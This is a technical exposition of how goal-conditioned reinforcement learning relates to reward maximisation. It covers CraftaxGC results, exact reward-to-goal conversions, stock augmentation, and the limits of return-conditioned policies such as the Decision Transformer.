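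CraftaxGC, Matthews and colleagues' goal-conditioned version of the survival game Craftax, has separate goals for different quantities of an item. For wood, there is a goal for holding each number of pieces from one to nine, then one for each range of five from 10–14 to 95–99. After a billion steps of training, one of their better agents succeeded 90% of the time at 10–14 pieces, 7% at 15–19 and 0% at 20–24. To get as much wood as possible, a user would have to find the highest range that the agent can still manage. Higher targets aren't always harder. The agent succeeded 81% of the time at holding two arrows, 1% at three and 69% at four, presumably because arrows come in pairs. Someone who wanted plenty of arrows would accept four instead of three, but holding four doesn't meet the goal of holding three.

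Stopping at a target is an advantage when the quantity leaves out something that matters. If the farmer needs only 30 apples, a robot with that target gains nothing by stripping the neighbour's tree, and it is free to do another job. This protection is incomplete if the robot maximises its *chance* of delivering 30 apples. If crates occasionally fall off the cart, it gains by picking a spare crate, then another in case it loses the first. Each precaution raises the chance of success by less than the one before, but still raises it, so the designer has to penalise effort or decide what chance is high enough.

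Colas and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of objective, for example by maximising walking speed while keeping power consumption below a threshold. They had partly tried this in a simulated epidemic, where an agent set its own constraints while trying to reduce economic and health costs. This required training an additional value function for each constraint.

### Every hour of the winter

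A heating system can bring a room to 20 degrees at a single moment, but keeping the room between 19 and 21 degrees all winter means staying in that range every hour. However well the heating has worked so far, it could still fail on a colder night later in the winter.

One approach is to give a reward of 1 for every hour within the band and let the episode continue. This rewards the total number of good hours but doesn't require an unbroken record. Suppose the temperature has a 0.1% chance of leaving the band in any given hour. Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, the room is within the band 99.9% of the time, but the chance of a winter without a single lapse is only 0.999²¹⁶⁰ ≈ 12%. That record is excellent for a bedroom, but a fridge holding vaccines that one warm hour can spoil would lose its stock in almost nine winters out of ten. The designer can use the same kind of temperature band in both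 cases, but has to choose between counting good hours and setting a flag at the first bad one.

With a flag, "31 March, with no lapse" is an ordinary goal, but only because the winter has an end date.

Discounting can favour speed over reliability here too, as it did on the delivery robot's ramp. Suppose a boiler at full power warms the room immediately but burns out after 200 hours, while a gentler setting takes 20 hours to warm the room and then keeps it warm indefinitely. With γ at 0.99 per hour, full power scores about 86.6 and the gentle setting 81.8, so the agent chooses full power and burns out the boiler. With γ at 0.999, the gentle setting scores far higher, so the agent would choose it.

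### Covering a building

A surveyor's robot should divide its time evenly among four rooms. If d(s) is the share of time it spends in room s, and travel takes no time, any reward that depends only on the current room gives an average of

Σ d(s) · r(s)

If one room pays more than the others, the best policy is to stay there. If all four pay the same, dividing the time evenly is optimal, but so is sitting in the kitchen all day. No goal room, and no other reward on the current room, makes even coverage the only best policy. The surveyor's aim is a distribution over states, and a common way to measure its spread is *entropy*:

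H(d) = −Σ d(s) · log₂ d(s)

The entropy of how a robot divides its time among four rooms is 2 bits if it splits the time evenly and 0 if it never leaves one room. When the objective is to maximize this entropy, the value of another hour in a room depends on how much time the robot already spends there. A fixed reward for each room can't reproduce that dependence.

If the robot only needs to visit each room at least once, adding four bits of memory to the state, one per room, makes "all four rooms visited" an ordinary goal. But that goal doesn't control how the robot divides its time among the rooms, and a robot arm has too many possible positions to track each one this way.

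Goal-conditioned methods usually achieve coverage by varying the goals. Each goal is an ordinary place, and the rule for drawing goals produces the spread. Colas and colleagues connect this to the *mutual information* between the goals Z and the states S that the agent reaches:

I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

The first term measures the variety of the goals, and the second measures how uncertain an observer would still be about the goal after seeing where the robot went. If the program draws the four rooms equally often and the robot always goes to the room drawn, the result is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If the robot ignores its instructions, the result is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. A robot that has only one goal also scores 0, however reliably it reaches that goal.

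### A wider definition of a goal

Colas and colleagues define goals broadly enough to include some of these objectives. They describe a goal as a set of constraints on one or several consecutive states, which would cover a night within the temperature band. Their formal definition is a pair:

g = (z_g, R_g)

Here z_g is a compact description of the goal, such as a list of coordinates or a sentence, and R_g is a function that measures progress towards it. The formal version is wider than the informal one, because R_g can be any reward function. The survey includes agents whose goal is a list of weights β, with

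R_g(s) = Σ β_i · R_i(s)

Agent57, which plays Atari games, has no goal state in the usual sense. It chooses its discount factor and how to weight an exploration bonus against the game's reward.

By this definition, "as many apples as possible" is a goal. The definition helps classify algorithms, and it led the survey to group together methods whose inventors had never mentioned goals. But if every reward function defines a goal, saying that goals can express an objective only means that a reward function can. The definition was also broader than practice, since in every reinforcement learning method the survey reviewed, a single state was enough to judge whether the agent had achieved its goal. Even "jump twice" required extra features in the state, and few researchers had tried reward functions with their own memory.

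### Learning without an end

An agent that keeps acquiring abilities can't finish either. A target of 100 skills would have the same defects as a target of 100 apples. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) look for the property that distinguishes such learning from related ideas. An observer considers a process *open-ended* if, for every time t, there is a later time t′ at which it produces an item new to that observer. The items can be of any kind, including goals and policies. A goal-conditioned problem is open-ended if its goals come from such a process.

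In temporal logic, the objective of continuing to produce new items would be G F new, which resembles the formula for the night patrol. The patrol robot needs only a few memory states, but whether an item is new depends on everything that came before it. An open-ended process must produce infinitely many different items, so no fixed amount of memory can keep track of them all.

Some trivial processes meet the definition. A program can set an agent the goal of counting to 10, then to 11, then to 12. It can also give a robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second target speeds of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, without ever repeating a target or reaching the limit. Sigaud and colleagues suggest either a more demanding observer or a *second-order* problem, in which the process also produces new goal spaces. A robot's goals might progress from positions to colours and then to melodies. They acknowledge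 that new goal spaces can be trivial too.

As with the night patrol, no finite record can verify that an agent is open-ended. Sigaud and colleagues propose plotting the number of new goals the agent has discovered or mastered and extrapolating the curve. If it levels off, the agent isn't open-ended, and if it keeps rising, even logarithmically, they count the agent as open-ended. They also point out a more serious limitation. Their definition doesn't require the agent to improve, so an agent could receive new goals forever, fail at every one, and still count as open-ended.

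### What hundreds of goals did in CraftaxGC

CraftaxGC isn't open-ended by this definition, because its goal spaces are finite. The full game has 512 goals, and a simpler version, Craftax-Classic, has 136. But it does show how an agent copes with more goals than it can master. Matthews and colleagues compared LEO, their method of updating all goals together, with PPO and PQN, two standard algorithms that learn only about the goal they are pursuing. They also tested PQN with hindsight relabelling.

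On the 136 goals, PPO did well and beat LEO. On the 512 goals, PPO and PQN both did poorly, relabelling helped PQN only slightly, and LEO was clearly better. Unlike PPO and PQN, LEO can learn a lot from the many episodes that miss their goal.

LEO did worse than the standard algorithms on many easy goals. Its network computes values for all the goals without receiving the agent's current goal as input, so it can't specialize in that goal. Dual LEO adds a second network that does receive the goal. For the goal of holding one piece of coal, the LEO network learned a poor policy early on, but that policy produced some successes for the second network to learn from. The second network then became good at the task, although the same kind of network never did when trained alone. The PPO version of Dual LEO got the best results of all the methods on both sets of goals, by a small margin on the set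 of 136 and a very large one on the set of 512.

Even so, most of the full game was still too hard. The PQN version of Dual LEO made a stone pickaxe in 87% of attempts and reached the first dungeon level in 20%, but it never made an iron pickaxe. Matthews and colleagues note that an agent that had mastered every goal could in theory nearly win the game if a user sent it to dungeon level 8, but this agent's success rate on that goal was 0%.

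The choice of training goals mattered too. The program drew only goals the agent had already achieved at least once, perhaps by accident. Without that rule, every method did significantly worse on the full game, though LEO's lead over the standard algorithms grew. When agents trained on random subsets of the 512 goals, PPO's average success fell steadily as the subset grew, while LEO's levelled off above about 150 goals. For the stone pickaxe, however, agents did better with more goals, probably because some of the others served as stepping stones, as even goals no user would request can do.

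### Choosing one's own goals

Agents that set and pursue their own goals are called *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end". It is tempting to think that such an agent no longer needs an objective from anyone. Suppose a household robot is deciding what to practise next:

| Goal | Success last week | Success this week | Times achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup | 98% | 98% | 900 |
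| Make a tossed coin land heads | 50% | 50% | 300 |
| Open a drawer | 20% | 40% | 60 |
| Stand a spoon on end | 1% | 1% | 2 |

Colas and colleagues review several rules for choosing goals. If the rule favours intermediate difficulty, the robot picks the coin, although practice will not help. If it favours novelty, the robot picks the spoon. If it favours *learning progress*, the change in the success rate, the robot picks the drawer. Many versions of this last rule ignore the sign of the change, so the robot also returns to skills it is losing. An owner who wants a cup of tea would pick the cup. The robot chooses its own goals, but somebody chose the rule that determines what it learns.

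Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Goal-Conditioned Policy with Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provide a clear example. One policy receives a random label ω and earns a reward when another network, the discriminator q, can guess the label from the resulting state s:

r = log q(ω | s) − log p(ω)

With eight equally likely labels, the reward is log 8 ≈ 2.08 when the discriminator is certain of the correct label and 0 when it guesses at random. The program turns the states that the first policy reaches into goals for a second policy, which the same discriminator rewards. Nobody lists the goals or writes a reward for each, but the formula that favours distinguishable behaviour stays fixed. The paper also proves, under strong assumptions, that enough progress on the goals the agent generates brings progress on goals from a given distribution. The amount of progress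 needed depends on how much the two sets of goals differ, so the guarantee is weakest when the agent's own goals have little to do with what people want.

Defenders of autotelic agents can reply that such a rule is very different from a goal state. A designer who had never seen the house could still use learning progress, because it doesn't refer to drawers. The agent may also find goals that nobody would have thought to write down. IMAGINE, an agent in the survey, recombines parts of sentences it already knows into goals beyond its experience. The rule does leave designers less to specify, but it still needs a space in which to measure novelty or progress, and people usually supply that too. Of the 27 systems that Colas and colleagues classify, 21 rely on reward functions that people defined in advance. The other six learn their own, but mostly within a narrow domain such as camera images.

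Human judgement of what is interesting can replace a fixed rule, but that judgement then becomes the objective, and it covers only the behaviour people see. Colas and colleagues argue that people want such agents to behave in ways they find interesting, so people should judge the results themselves. The observer in Sigaud and colleagues' definition can also be a person. This approach has an advantage over any formula because people can recognise an interesting skill that they could never have specified.

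Goal generation therefore moves the objective into the rule for choosing goals. How much this matters depends on what the goals are for. In CraftaxGC they are practice for requests that a user makes later, and a poor rule shows up as a low success rate on those requests. If nobody gives the agent another instruction, the rule is its only objective. A household robot that seeks novelty would then have a reason to break every vase, since each one breaks into a different pattern of pieces.

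## Exact conversions of reward maximisation into goal reaching

Any objective with bounded rewards can be converted into the goal of reaching one particular state, so that the policy most likely to reach that state also has the highest expected return. This includes the objective of the farmer who wanted as many apples as possible and could not find a good number to use as a goal. The conversions add states and chance events to the environment, which carry the information that a plain goal set leaves out. They don't contradict the finding that rewards can produce policy orderings that no goal set can, because that finding takes the environment as given.

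### A lottery at the end of the episode

The simplest conversion starts by rescaling the rewards so that they lie between 0 and 1. After each step, the program then does two things:

1. It ends the episode with probability 1 − γ.
2. If the episode has ended, it moves the agent to a state called "success" with a probability equal to the reward for that step, and otherwise to one called "failure".

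The episode survives until step t with probability γ^t, ends right after it with probability 1 − γ, and then leads to success with probability r_t. Adding up all the steps gives

P(success) = Σ γ^t · (1 − γ) · E[r_t] = (1 − γ) · E[Σ γ^t r_t]

The right-hand side is the expected return multiplied by a constant, so ranking policies by their chance of success gives exactly the same order as ranking them by return. Suppose γ is 0.9 and one policy earns 0.5 at every step forever. Its chance of success is 0.5 no matter when the episode ends. A second policy earns nothing for three steps and 1 at every step after that. It succeeds if the episode does not end in the first three draws, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729. The discounted returns are 5 and 7.29, ten times the success probabilities, so the second policy ranks higher on both measures.

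The second draw is enough to handle the gamble on which every useful goal set failed. If the program sends the agent from B to success every time and from C one time in five, each action's chance of success equals its value under the reward, so d is the best action. The transition probability from C to success now encodes that C is worth a fifth as much as B.

The first draw is the same random switch-off that explained the delivery robot's discount. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it for tasks with a goal and forbidden states. Without a discount, repeated updates of the value function may not converge to a single answer. They are guaranteed to converge if each episode has a probability 1 − γ of ending immediately, in which case only the current state counts.

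Because the conversion is exact, it also preserves the reward's faults. With γ at 0.99, the delivery robot still takes the wet ramp.

### Costs on the way to a certain end

Bonet and Geffner (2009), in *Solving POMDPs*, had a practical reason for converting rewards into goals. Their algorithm, RTDP-Bel, handled only goal problems, in which the agent pays a positive cost for every action until it reaches a target state. They wanted to compare it with algorithms designed for discounted rewards. In the problems they studied, the agent gets only clues about which state it is in, but the conversion works in the same way when it sees everything:

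1. Multiply every reward by −1, which turns it into a cost.
2. Add a constant C, larger than the largest reward, so that every cost is positive.
3. Remove the discount, and let every action lead to a new target state with probability 1 − γ.

For any policy,

expected return = C/(1 − γ) − expected cost before the target

When γ = 0.9 and C = 2, the policy that always earns 0.5 receives a penalty of 1.5 per step for an average of ten steps, so its expected total penalty is 15. The expected total for the policy that starts earning after three steps is 12.71. Subtracting these totals from 20 gives the policies' original returns, 5 and 7.29.

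Here the agent eventually reaches the target under every policy, so a test for reaching the target would score all policies the same. Only the action costs distinguish them. Bonet and Geffner conclude that goal problems are more expressive than discounted ones. This is true of goal problems as they define them, where every action has a cost, but it doesn't follow for an agent given only a goal state.

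The conversion let RTDP-Bel, an algorithm built for reaching goals, compete on reward-maximisation problems. On the six largest benchmark problems, it found the best policy in four and came within the margin of error of the best in the other two. It did worse on the three smallest. Bonet and Geffner also found it useful to skip jumps to the artificial target during simulation, because the jumps cut runs short and the cost from the target onwards is known to be zero.

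### Counting the reward collected so far

Another approach leaves the environment's dynamics unchanged but extends the state s to (s, c), where c is the total reward collected so far, such as the number of apples in the cart. "A total of at least T" is then an ordinary goal.

With a fixed T, this goal can favour the wrong policy. Suppose one option yields a sure 6 and another yields 10 or 0 with equal probability:

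| Option | Average | Chance of reaching a target of 8 | Chance of reaching a target drawn evenly from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10 or 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A target of 8 favours the gamble, although its average is lower. Drawing the target at random restores the right order. If V is the target, drawn uniformly from 0 to 10, a total of x reaches it with probability x/10. The chance that an uncertain total X reaches it is therefore

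P(X ≥ V) = E[X] / 10

The farmer can use the same method. If his target is drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 apples, he succeeds 30% of the time by stopping at 30, 50% by picking all the low branches and 40% by climbing the ladder. These success rates rank the three policies in the same order as their average yields. He no longer needs to know the best safe yield in advance, but he does need an upper limit that no policy can exceed. If he sets the limit at 100 and a good tree could yield 120, picking the last 20 apples doesn't increase his chance of success.

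(The success lottery uses the same trick on a smaller scale. Entering the success state with probability r amounts to drawing a target between 0 and 1 and checking whether the step's reward reaches it.)

*Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) proves the general result that maximising expected utility can be restated as maximising the chance of reaching a random target. Economists usually describe a person's attitude to risk by a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, and assume that the person maximises its average. If u is increasing, continuous and bounded, it can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It then has the properties of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is at most x. If that quantity is the target, u(x) can be read as the probability that x reaches it, so an action's expected utility is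 its chance of reaching the target. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) shows that Savage's 1954 axioms, which are usually given in support of expected utility, equally support choosing the action most likely to meet an uncertain target.

On this reading, caution means expecting low targets. Compare a sure 4 with the same gamble on 10 or 0. If targets are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the gamble meets the target with probability 0.5 and the sure 4 with probability 0.4. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 5, the gamble's probability is still 0.5, but the sure 4's rises to 0.8. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest several possible meanings for the random target, such as a threshold for ruin that the person doesn't know exactly, but find none of them completely convincing. This matters less for a designer, because a program can draw the target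 at random.

### Why the agent must not see the target

The equivalence holds only if the target is independent of the outcome. If the farmer set targets from each robot's own record, a robot that always picked 3 apples might face targets between 0 and 4 and succeed 75% of the time. A robot that always picked 6 and faced targets between 0 and 10 would succeed only 60% of the time.

A goal-conditioned agent breaks the condition less obviously, because it learns the target before it chooses. It takes the sure 6 when the target is at most 6 and the gamble when the target is higher. It succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is higher than with either fixed choice. But its average total is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6, which is less than the 6 it would get by always taking the sure option.

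The program therefore has to hide the target from the agent until the end to reproduce reward maximisation, which removes the input that makes the agent goal-conditioned. If the agent sees the target, it is solving a different problem, which may still be useful when someone wants a particular total rather than the largest one.

### Stock augmentation

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, study what an agent can optimise once its state includes past reward. They call the running total the *stock*, a device that Bäuerle and Ott introduced in 2011 for avoiding bad outcomes. It changes after each reward by the rule

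c′ = (c + r) / γ

Dividing by γ keeps the past and the future on the same scale. At any step t, if G_t is the discounted return still to come,

c₀ + G₀ = γ^t · (c_t + G_t)

so an agent that controls the sum of its present stock and its future return also controls the total from the start. The initial stock c₀ acts as the target. Without discounting, and with a reward of 1 per apple, an agent that starts with a stock of −3 and wants to finish as near to 0 as possible picks three apples. Starting it at −2 makes it pick two, with no further training.

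The designer chooses a function f, and the agent maximises the average of f(c₀ + G₀). Ávila Pires and colleagues extend *dynamic programming*, the standard method of computing a policy by working backwards from later steps to earlier ones, to these objectives. The table shows where they can guarantee that it finds the best policy:

| Objective | f(x) | Limited episodes, no discount | Limited episodes, discount | Endless episodes, discount |
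|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average return | x | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest average distance from the target | −\|x\| | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest average shortfall below the target | min(x, 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest average squared distance | −x² | Yes | Yes | No |
| Best chance of exceeding the target | 1 if x > 0, else 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Best chance of exceeding the target by a margin m | 1 if x > m, else 0 | Yes | No | No |

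The fifth row is essentially the goal "a total of at least T", and it loses its guarantee when episodes have no time limit. Ávila Pires and colleagues give a small example. One action earns 1 and ends the episode, while the other earns nothing and changes nothing. The goal is a total above zero. At every step, waiting once more is harmless because the agent can still collect the reward afterwards. A method that compares one action at a time therefore rates the two actions equally, and can produce a policy that waits for ever. A score that changes smoothly with the return, like those in the first three rows, rules this out.

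The last row fails earlier because discounting shrinks the return but not the margin. A designer can avoid the problem by including the margin in the initial stock, which turns the sixth row into the fifth.

Dynamic programming with stock can also optimise some objectives that no average of f can express. One such objective gives the maximum score to a policy that never ends below zero and the minimum score to any other, so a 1% risk of failure is as bad as certain failure. Dynamic programming can optimise this objective if episodes are limited in length and undiscounted, although Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that no reward function is equivalent to the objective, even one that takes the stock as an input.

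Other objectives still cannot be expressed this way. Suppose the designer wants a total of 0 in half of all episodes and 1 in the other half. A policy that always gets 0 and one that always gets 1 are equally far from this objective, but tossing a coin before each episode to choose between them meets it exactly. Dynamic programming assumes that swapping one continuation for an equally good one never changes the score, and here it does. The surveyor's objective of covering four rooms evenly is similar, because it also concerns the distribution of outcomes rather than any single outcome.

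### One agent, many totals

Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a neural-network agent, DηN, and trained it to hit requested totals. In a small gridworld with rewards of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, a single agent produced totals from −8 to 7 with an average error of at most 0.15. In a second world, where γ was one half and the agent could collect only positive rewards, it learned to hit smaller totals by waiting until discounting had made the reward small enough. This solution is correct, but someone who requested a small total might not expect the agent to reach it by delaying.

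The harder test was the video game Pong, where the total is the agent's points minus its opponent's, again discounted:

| Requested total | Average total | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The agent could lose by a chosen amount more reliably than it could win by four, probably because its training data contained few such wins. Ávila Pires and colleagues also had to cut episodes from thirty minutes to twenty-five seconds, because the agent can do little to change its discounted total late in a long episode. With γ at 0.997 and fifteen actions per second, a point scored after a minute changes that total by only 0.07.

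The results in Pong also depended on a form of relabelling called *stock editing*, and Ávila Pires and colleagues could not reproduce them without it. A point scored with a stock of −3 would have been scored in the same way with a stock of 5, so the program can replay a recorded stretch of play with any starting stock. Methods that use reward machines can likewise replay steps with a different memory state, provided that the memory state does not affect what happens in the environment.

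### Discounts that change with time

A constant γ discounts every step of delay by the same factor, but people often don't. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) gives the example of someone who prefers $1 now to $1.10 tomorrow, but prefers $1.10 in 366 days to $1 in 365. *Hyperbolic* discounting allows this. If a reward after t days has the weight 1/(1 + t), delaying it from today to tomorrow halves its value, while delaying it by a day a year from now barely reduces it.

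Moghimi and colleagues extend stock augmentation to any discount that never rises with time. Their method divides the stock by a factor that differs from step to step, and the policy takes the time as well as the stock as input. This lets them drop the requirement that shrinking all returns by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, which admits objectives such as a high average with a low variance. The guarantee requires an episode length that is fixed and known in advance. For problems that never end, they offer an approximation in which the agent follows the chosen preferences up to some horizon and then switches to ordinary discounted reward. The coin-toss objective remains unsolved because their proof still relies on the assumption that it violates.

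In one of Moghimi and colleagues' examples, an agent in a grid can end at one of six squares, which differ in how far away they are and how risky their payoffs are. The second pays 70 or nothing, the fourth always pays 20, and the sixth, the furthest, pays 40 or 30. They combined three attitudes to risk with two kinds of discounting, and a different square was best under each of the six combinations. A person who named the fourth square as the goal state would therefore also be choosing an attitude to risk and a kind of discounting, perhaps without noticing.

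The success lottery also works with unusual discounts if the episode has a fixed length. The program picks one step in advance, with probability proportional to that step's weight, and uses the reward at that step for the draw. Without a discount, each step of a fifty-step episode has a one in fifty chance of being picked. The program can't pick a step this way in an endless episode with hyperbolic weights, because the weights add up to infinity.

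### What the conversions cost

All these constructions start from a reward function that somebody has already written. The lottery's success state has no meaning of its own, so an agent shown a photograph of it would learn nothing about apples or room temperatures. Converting a reward therefore doesn't help a person who finds it hard to specify one. The lottery also can't express any ordering that Markov rewards can't express, such as the sorting robot's.

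The lottery also discards information. One ordinary episode is enough to measure the value of a policy that earns exactly 0.5 at every step, but a lottery episode yields only a success or a failure. Large penalties make this worse, because the rescaled range has to include them. Suppose rewards normally lie between 0 and 1, but a collision gives a reward of −50. Two policies that never collide and earn an average of 0.5 and 0.6 per step then succeed 99.0% and 99.2% of the time. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 18,000 episodes of each.

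Hindsight relabelling doesn't help here, although it overcame the same shortage of successes for the robot arm. An episode that misses the success state reaches only the failure state, so relabelling it produces an example of how to fail. The program could avoid the noise by replacing each draw with its probability of success, but that probability is the original reward multiplied by 1 − γ, so the most efficient way to learn the converted task is to undo the conversion. Running totals work better because they offer many goals, which is why stock editing works.

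But an agent that uses its running total must keep receiving rewards after training. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that earlier work had overlooked this requirement. An ordinary agent doesn't need rewards after training, because its policy depends only on the state. The same is true of an agent trained on the success lottery.

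Their example has two objectives, and the score is the lower of the two totals. Suppose a robot distributes apples to two families, and its owner cares about the family that gets less. Chance decides which family gets the first 4 apples, and the robot decides which gets the next 4. If the robot knows who got the first 4, it gives the rest to the other family, and the score is always 4. If it doesn't know, it chooses wrongly half the time and leaves one family with nothing, so the average score is 2.

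Many rewards are harder to measure than a count of apples. Vamplew and Foale mention robots whose training rewards came from thermal cameras, motion-capture systems and accelerometers that would be impractical to install wherever the robot works. A simulator may compute rewards from internal variables that no real sensor measures. Sensors can also fail, and the robot then loses track of its total reward even though it can still observe everything else.

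Vamplew and Foale's remedy is to train a model that predicts the reward from what the robot can observe. But when the actual outcome is hidden, the model can only predict the average. After the first delivery it would predict 2 apples for each family, which is never true and never came up in the robot's training. The robot would again choose wrongly half the time and score 2 on average. It would do better to take a fixed route that always gives each family 3 apples, if there were one. But a robot trained with the true rewards wouldn't learn to take that route, because with full information it can score 4. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend using the predicted rewards during training as well if the true ones won't be available later, so that the robot learns to take the route that scores 3.

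## Policies conditioned on a desired return

The agent that hit requested scores in Pong had to work out, by dynamic programming, what it could still earn from every situation. There is a simpler way to build an agent that takes a total as its input. It needs only recordings of past behaviour and the reward that each one earned:

1. Label each recorded trajectory with its return.
2. Train a network to predict the recorded action from the state and the label.
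3. When the agent acts, supply a high return as the label.

The policy is conditioned on a requested return instead of a goal state, and a return, unlike a goal state, can depend on the route. Two pushes that both leave the block at (12, 9) can therefore have different labels. If the reward function deducts points for hanging over the table's edge, the straight push might earn 10 and the push along the edge 4, and an agent asked for a return of 10 would copy the straight push. Because the label describes the whole recording, a person could watch each run and give it a single score, without writing a reward for individual steps.

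### From upside-down reinforcement learning to the Decision Transformer

In 2019 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed conditioning policies on a desired return, under the name *upside-down reinforcement learning*. His agents predict actions from returns, the reverse of what an ordinary critic does. Each agent receives a command, which consists of a desired return or other goal and the number of steps in which to achieve it. In 2021 Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer, which reads the history of an episode as well as the current state. After each step the program subtracts the reward from the desired return, so an agent asked for 10 that has earned 3 is then asked for 7. The reach-avoid agent RADT is a later adaptation of this model.

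The method is closely related to imitating relabelled episodes. For every pair of steps in an episode, Ghosh and colleagues treat the earlier action as a correct example of how to reach the later state in the time between them. A 50-step episode yields 1,225 such examples. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) analyses both methods within one framework, treating a requested return as a goal for the running total of reward. In this framework, the Decision Transformer is essentially a single round of upside-down reinforcement learning on recorded data.

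### Asking for 10

With unlimited data and a perfect network, training reproduces the frequencies in the recordings. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to write the result as

π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) · P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

Here β is the policy that gathered the data and R is the requested return. The formula reweights β toward actions that were often followed by a return of R.

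In the earlier choice between a sure 6 and an even gamble on 10 or 0, if each option accounts for half the data, then a quarter of the runs earned 10, and all of those runs gambled. A policy conditioned on a return of 10 therefore gambles with probability 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.

| Requested return | Share of the data | What the policy does | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | Always gambles | 5 |
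| 6 | 50% | Always takes the sure 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 25% | Always gambles | 5 |

An agent asked for the highest return in the data earns 5 on average, less than the 5.5 averaged by the random policy that gathered the data. It behaves exactly the same way when asked for a return of 0. No recording has a return of 8, so the agent's response to a request for 8 depends on how the network generalises.

Asking for a return of 6 works here, but a reasonable request can still lead to poor results. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling task with three actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5, and the third is a worse gamble. When the training data come from random choices, a third of the runs with a return of 1 used the second action. An agent asked for 1, the highest achievable average,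 therefore chooses the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data only makes the agent copy these proportions more accurately.

The agent doesn't maximise its chance of getting the return the user requested. Suppose a robot has two keys for a stiff lock, and earns 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. Key A works 90% of the time and key B 10%, but the robot used key B in nine of every ten recorded attempts. Each key therefore produced half of the recorded successes, so a robot asked for 1 picks each key equally often and opens the lock half the time. If asked for 0, it almost always uses key B. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that in some tasks no request produces good behaviour.

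### When a request can be trusted

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a guarantee. It has three conditions:

- *Near-determinism.* At each step, the chance that the reward or the next state differs from a fixed prediction is at most ε.
- *Coverage.* From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded behaviour earns the requested return.
- *Consistency.* The request falls by each reward received, as in the Decision Transformer.

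If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and an episode has H steps, the average return falls short of the request by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

With ten steps, ε at 0.001 and α at one quarter, the shortfall is at most 0.6 out of a possible 10. If only 1% of runs earned the requested return, the limit is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the possible 10. In a fully deterministic world, the shortfall is zero for any covered request, and the agent behaves optimally if the user requests the best achievable return, which the user has to know in advance.

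Coverage can be very hard to obtain even in a deterministic environment. In a simplified version of one of their examples, an agent chooses one of two machines and may then press its button up to twenty times, but once it fails to press, it earns nothing more. Machine 1 gives a reward of 1 per press and machine 2 gives 0.5. In the data, the agent chose the machines equally often, but pressed with probability 0.1 at each step on machine 1 and 0.5 on machine 2. About 90% of the runs that earned 3 used machine 2, so an agent asked for a return of 3 usually picks the worse machine. To make it prefer machine 1, the user must request more than 10, the most machine 2 can give. Fewer than one recorded run in ten billion earned that much. Dynamic programming needs far less data, because it can learn from a few recorded presses that machine 1 gives more per press and that the agent can press again.

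Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation in which a point moves around a plane. They trained agents on 100 random walks of 400 steps, using three reward functions. The first gave a reward of 1 in the goal region and −1 per step in a ring around it, so most walks that reached the goal lost more in the ring than they gained at the goal. The return-conditioned agents never learned to earn a positive return with this reward. They also struggled when the reward was 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere, but did well when it rose gradually towards the goal. Even then, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), a method based on dynamic programming, did better. Hindsight relabelling, by contrast, worked best with a plain success-or-failure reward. Conditioning on returns can therefore require some of the reward design that goals were meant to avoid.

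Conditioning a policy on a desired return avoids the instability of training a critic, and it can work well with a few good demonstrations. The Decision Transformer beat the methods based on dynamic programming when given only 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand manipulating a pen, though those methods improved with 5,000 expert trajectories.

### Repeating the process

The results so far concern one round of training on fixed data. Upside-down reinforcement learning then gathers new data with the trained policy, labels it and trains again, which can help. For example, if the robot with the two keys always receives a request for 1, it uses key A in 50% of attempts after the first round, 90% after the second and about 99% after the third. But the agent asked for 10 already gambles every time, so further rounds don't change its behaviour. In these one-step tasks, repetition favours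 the action most likely to produce exactly the requested return, even if its average return is lower.

For goal states, Ghosh and colleagues prove that the imitation objective, minus a correction of 4T(T − 1)α², is a lower bound on the chance of success, up to a constant. T is the episode length and α is the largest change in action probabilities between the old policy and the new one. With 50 steps and a change of 1%, the correction is 0.98, nearly the whole range of a probability. The bound is weak unless the policy changes very slowly.

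Štrupl and colleagues prove stronger results. In deterministic environments, repeated rounds converge to optimal policies. After any fixed number of rounds, the chance of achieving the requested goal changes only slightly if the environment becomes slightly random. As the number of rounds goes to infinity, they prove similar stability in two special cases, one of which is a deterministic environment with a single optimal policy. They also prove this stability in the limit, without those restrictions, for a version that mixes some uniformly random actions into the policy after each round. A later online variant of the Decision Transformer similarly keeps its actions varied.

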